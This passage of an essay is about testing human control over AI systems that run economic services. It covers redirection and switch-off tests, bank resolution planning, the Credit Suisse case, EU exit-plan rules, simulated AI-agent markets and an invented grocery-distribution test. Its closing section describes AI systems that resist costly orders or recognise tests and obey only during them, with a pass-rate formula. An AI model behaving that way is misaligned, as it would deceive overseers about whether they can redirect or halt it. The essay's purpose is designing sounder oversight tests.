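A test of redirection starts with an order, such as to sell less beef, from someone with the authority to give it. Testers then check whether the order reached the AI system, whether the system changed its plans, whether the warehouse sent different goods and whether the shops stocked them. If the output doesn't change, these checks show where the order failed. Testers also need a comparison, since beef sales might have fallen anyway. They can choose at random which towns get the change and compare them with the rest. The pass mark should specify the size of the change, the deadline and the acceptable cost. A system might obey cheap orders and block expensive ones, so some of the test orders should cost its operator money.

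People can also switch the AI systems off for a set time and run the service themselves. This tests their fallback capacity and would be one way to follow Moon and Boudreaux's advice to benchmark reversibility. To pass, they must maintain a specified share of normal service, and the test must last longer than any stocks. If shops hold four days of food, a three-day test can succeed without any deliveries. Even a longer test can overstate fallback capacity, because staff may get through two weeks by working overtime and postponing repairs.

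The fourth method is to simulate an economy of AI agents and give it orders that would be too dangerous or expensive to try in reality. The simulated economy passes if its output matches the orders in nearly every run. The weakness is that the real economy may behave differently.

### What banks have to show in a living will

Bank regulators have the most similar experience, because they also must check an ability that everyone hopes never to use. US law requires the largest banks to file resolution plans, known as living wills, that describe how they could go through bankruptcy in a reasonable time and in a way that substantially reduces the risk of serious harm to the country's financial stability.

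In April 2016 the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) ruled on the resolution plans of eight banks. They jointly found that five of the plans were not credible or would not allow an orderly bankruptcy, according to their *Agencies announce determinations and provide feedback on resolution plans* (2016). Each regulator also rejected one plan that the other did not. Citigroup's was the only plan that neither rejected, though it too had weaknesses. The five banks had until October to correct the faults. If they did not, regulators could make them hold more capital or limit their growth, and after two more years could force them to sell businesses. Four of the five had satisfied the regulators by December, but Wells Fargo had not, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators Issue Determinations on Revised SIFI Resolution Plans* (2016).

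Citigroup had the best result in 2016 and the worst in 2024, after regulators tested it under conditions its plan had not assumed. They had it simulate closing out its derivatives, contracts whose value depends on things such as interest rates, first quickly and then again after having time to check the results. According to the Federal Reserve and FDIC's letter to the bank (2024), its systems could not take in new scenarios and assumptions, and unreliable data contributed to materially wrong estimates of the capital and cash it would need. Citigroup had managed its collateral well in a separate exercise with altered conditions.

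The two regulators disagreed about how serious this was. The FDIC called it a deficiency, a weakness that could undermine the plan, while the Federal Reserve called it a shortcoming, which only raises questions about the plan. Under their rules, the milder finding applies when they disagree. Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase also had shortcomings, according to the Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Agencies announce results of resolution plan review* (2024). Testers of an AI-run service could avoid some of this disagreement by setting the pass mark before they see the results.

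By the next round, all four banks had corrected their problems with derivatives and the regulators found no new weaknesses, according to the Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters* (2026). Citigroup also passed a new exercise in which parts of the bank ran short of money after a bankruptcy filing. But the Federal Reserve and FDIC's new letter to Citigroup (2026) says that work continues on a data management weakness they identified in the bank's 2021 plan. Repeated tests backed by penalties seem to make banks better prepared, though some problems take years to fix.

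### Why Switzerland left its plan unused

In March 2023, customers withdrew so much money from Credit Suisse that the bank was at risk of immediate insolvency, according to the Swiss financial regulator, FINMA (2023). Al Arabiya's *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn, Swiss watchdog says* (2023) reports that months earlier the bank had earned full marks for its resolution planning.

FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, had a plan for Credit Suisse ready to carry out on Sunday 19 March 2023. Shareholders would have lost everything, and bonds worth 57 billion Swiss francs would have become new shares. The Financial Stability Board's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023) says the bank would have reopened on Monday under new managers, with capital of about 44% of its risk-weighted assets. The authorities instead arranged for UBS, the other large international Swiss bank, to take it over. The government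 used emergency law to deny both banks' shareholders a vote, and guaranteed UBS against up to 9 billion francs of losses.

The authorities had several reasons. Credit Suisse already had plenty of capital. It was failing because customers had lost confidence in it, and more capital might not have restored that confidence. Officials feared that imposing losses on bondholders while markets were nervous could start a wider financial crisis. There was also some doubt about how American regulators and courts would treat the new shares. And a takeover by UBS looked simpler and quicker.

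Most people interviewed for the Expert Group on Banking Stability's *The need for reform after the demise of Credit Suisse* (2023) thought the plan's risks could be overcome. The group left open whether the plan could have worked. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, concluded that officials could have carried it out. Both may be right, since officials could have followed every step and customers might still have left. Switzerland's government, the Federal Council, says a parliamentary inquiry found in December 2024 that the takeover was preferable to the alternatives.

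Swiss and foreign officials had rehearsed the plan in detail, so they had good evidence that they could carry it out, but much less about whether they would choose to. FINMA had the formal authority to start a resolution, but the central bank could in effect veto it, because no one else could supply enough cash. The expert group found that nobody had publicly explained who decided against the plan, or how.

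A test of control over AI systems should include the ministers and executives who would make the real decision, and should offer them an easier option than using that control. If an AI-run grocery company were failing, for example, they might let a larger AI-run rival absorb it. Shops would stay stocked, but people would have fewer alternatives the next time a company failed. Switzerland is now in that position because it has no other large bank that could take over UBS.

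The Swiss plan was also inflexible. The expert group suggests that a temporary bridge bank might have given FINMA more time and allowed it to sell parts of Credit Suisse. The bank also had a separate recovery plan, which was meant to prevent failure. Global Relay's *Swiss regulator calls for more powers after Credit Suisse collapse* reports that some steps in that plan could not be carried out as intended, although FINMA had approved them.

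### Plans for leaving a technology supplier

A firm that depends on an AI company needs to know whether it could leave. Financial firms in the European Union already have to plan for this under *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554 on digital operational resilience for the financial sector* (2022), usually called the Digital Operational Resilience Act or DORA. They must be able to end contracts with technology suppliers without disrupting their business, breaking other rules or giving clients a worse service. They must identify alternatives, plan how to move the services and data, review their exit plans regularly and make sure the plans are "sufficiently tested".

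Those words allow very different tests. Managers could discuss the move to another supplier, or they could transfer one real service and run it there for a month. Only the transfer would show whether the new supplier can read the old one's files. If every supplier used the same underlying AI model, even a successful transfer would do little to help a bank that had to stop using that model.

A companion rule, the European Union's *RTS on ICT risk management framework* (2024), requires financial firms to test whether their continuity plans would keep critical functions going. Such a test comes close to running a service without AI, but a bank could pass it by switching to a second computer system, without showing that people could do the work.

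### Simulated markets of AI agents

Microsoft researchers built one of the most detailed simulated markets. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, had some AI agents shop for customers and others sell for restaurants or building contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each shopping agent had to find a business that offered everything its customer wanted, at the lowest price it could get. They scored each purchase as:

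benefit = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't. The value is twice the average price of the order, so a meal that costs $20 on average has a value of $40. A customer who wanted outdoor seating and pays $18 at a restaurant that has it gets a benefit of $40 − $18, or $22. If they pay $15 at a restaurant without it, the benefit is −$15.

When the agents received the three best matches at the start, the best models came close to the highest possible total benefit. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, and longer lists of results didn't help. Going from three results to 100 lowered the total benefit by 4% with OpenAI's GPT-4o, by 44% with its GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and by 65% with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Every model also favoured the first offer it received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time. Answering first gave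 a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage.

People would find it hard to steer a market like this by shopping, because a restaurant would gain more by answering quickly than by cooking what they wanted. But the experiment used 2025 models, and the agents did not learn from one purchase to the next. The customers' wants also stayed fixed, so the experiment didn't directly test whether customers could redirect the market. A better test would change what half the customers wanted and measure whether the businesses changed what they sold.

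Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) came closer to this in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* They tracked every rupee as 100 AI agents worked, shopped and ran businesses in a simulated tourist district in Nepal. Business revenue was 4.6 times higher in runs with 12 times as many arrivals than in runs with few tourists. Wages hardly differed, and owners changed only about 0.3% of menu prices in either case.

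In other runs, 20 randomly chosen agents received 5,000 rupees each. Thirteen simulated days later they still had 97% of the money, whereas people typically spend 20% to 50% of a windfall. A government that tried to steer this town by attracting customers or handing out money would have increased firms' takings or agents' savings and changed little else.

The set-up explains part of this. Owners could change prices but rarely tried to, and Regmi and colleagues did not test whether reminding them that they could raise wages would have made a difference. Replacing the AI model with another changed every outcome they measured, including a 23% fall in median wealth, so a simulation would need repeating whenever firms adopted a new model. The length of a run also mattered, as the agents' wealth ranking had barely changed after two weeks but shifted much more in a single 26-week run.

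*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) describes it as an open question whether AI agents are a good approximation of people in markets. This is a smaller problem for simulating an AI-run economy, because testers could use the same models that run the real firms. They would still have to model how people respond and how long it takes to grow beans or move a lorry. *AI Agent Economics* (2026) warns that a simulation with assigned buyers and sellers shows only how agents behave within those roles.

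Some newer simulations, such as the one in *AgentEconomist* (2026), include households, firms, a government and a bank, with policies that researchers can adjust. Testers could try out a tax in one before a government imposed it. If the simulated firms ignored the tax, testers would have good reason to investigate before relying on it in reality. Even if the firms responded, a real trial would still be necessary.

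### An illustration: testing grocery distribution

The following test and its numbers are invented. AI systems run a country's grocery distribution, and the company that operates them earns more from beef than from beans. A public body independent of the company designs the test so that the company can't choose easy tasks.

| Stage | What the testers do | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Give the company's own AI models an order for less beef and more beans in 50 simulated runs | Deliveries follow the order in at least 48 runs, without shortages |
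| Planted errors | Slip 30 bad delivery requests into those that staff review over three months | Staff catch at least 27 |
| Changed instruction | Choose six of 12 similar towns by lot, and have the food minister order a fifth less beef there and enough beans to replace it | Within two weeks, beef deliveries fall by at least 15% in all six towns but hardly change in the others, and no town has more empty shelves |
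| Running without AI | Have people plan all deliveries for two weeks in one region of 500,000 people | In the second week, shops get at least 90% of their usual basic foods |

Because a lottery chose the six towns, the third result is hard to attribute to anything but the order. If the order had no effect, the chance that those towns would have the six largest falls in beef deliveries is one in 924. The order also costs the company money, which gives a system that puts profit first a reason to resist.

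The stages can give different results, and each failure would need a different repair. If deliveries follow the minister's order but the region runs short of food without AI, people can redirect the system but can't replace it. The country would then need more trained planners, and it shouldn't rely on halting the system until it had them.

### What such a test could miss

A regional test is too small to show what would happen if every region lost its AI systems. If the country has 120 such regions and one loses 30% of its deliveries, the other 119 can make up the loss by sending about 0.25% of theirs. If all 120 lose 30% at once, none has anything to spare. A regional test also leaves AI systems switched on in the banks, power stations and fuel depots that the lorries depend on.

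A national test would reveal these connections but could do serious harm. If each person normally spends $10 a day on groceries, the two-week regional test puts $70 million of sales at risk, while a national one would risk $8.4 billion. Some people might also go without food or medicine. Testers could start with two closely connected services in one region, such as groceries and fuel, and stop as soon as supplies fell below an agreed level. This would find some of the connections while keeping the harm tolerable, but it would miss any failure that appears only in a nationwide shutdown.

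AI systems might also recognise a test and behave differently while it lasts. This doesn't require much intelligence. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected official emissions tests and made the cars run cleaner until the tests were over. If an AI system recognises a fraction *q* of tests and always obeys during those, and otherwise obeys a fraction *p* of orders, then:

share of tests passed = *q* + (1 − *q*) × *p*

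Suppose an AI system obeys every order it recognises as a test, but only 20% of real orders and of tests it doesn't recognise. If it recognises 90% of tests, it would pass 92% of them. More tests of the same kind wouldn't expose the problem, because the pass rate would stay at about 92%.

Testers could make a test harder for an AI system to recognize by using orders that people really want carried out. When a government changes a food subsidy or a school changes its menus, testers could record what they expect to happen and check later whether it did. The AI system couldn't tell from the order that it was being tested, because the order would be real. This works for changes that people make often, but it could rarely be used to test an order to halt a whole food supply, because a government would hardly ever have an ordinary reason to give one.
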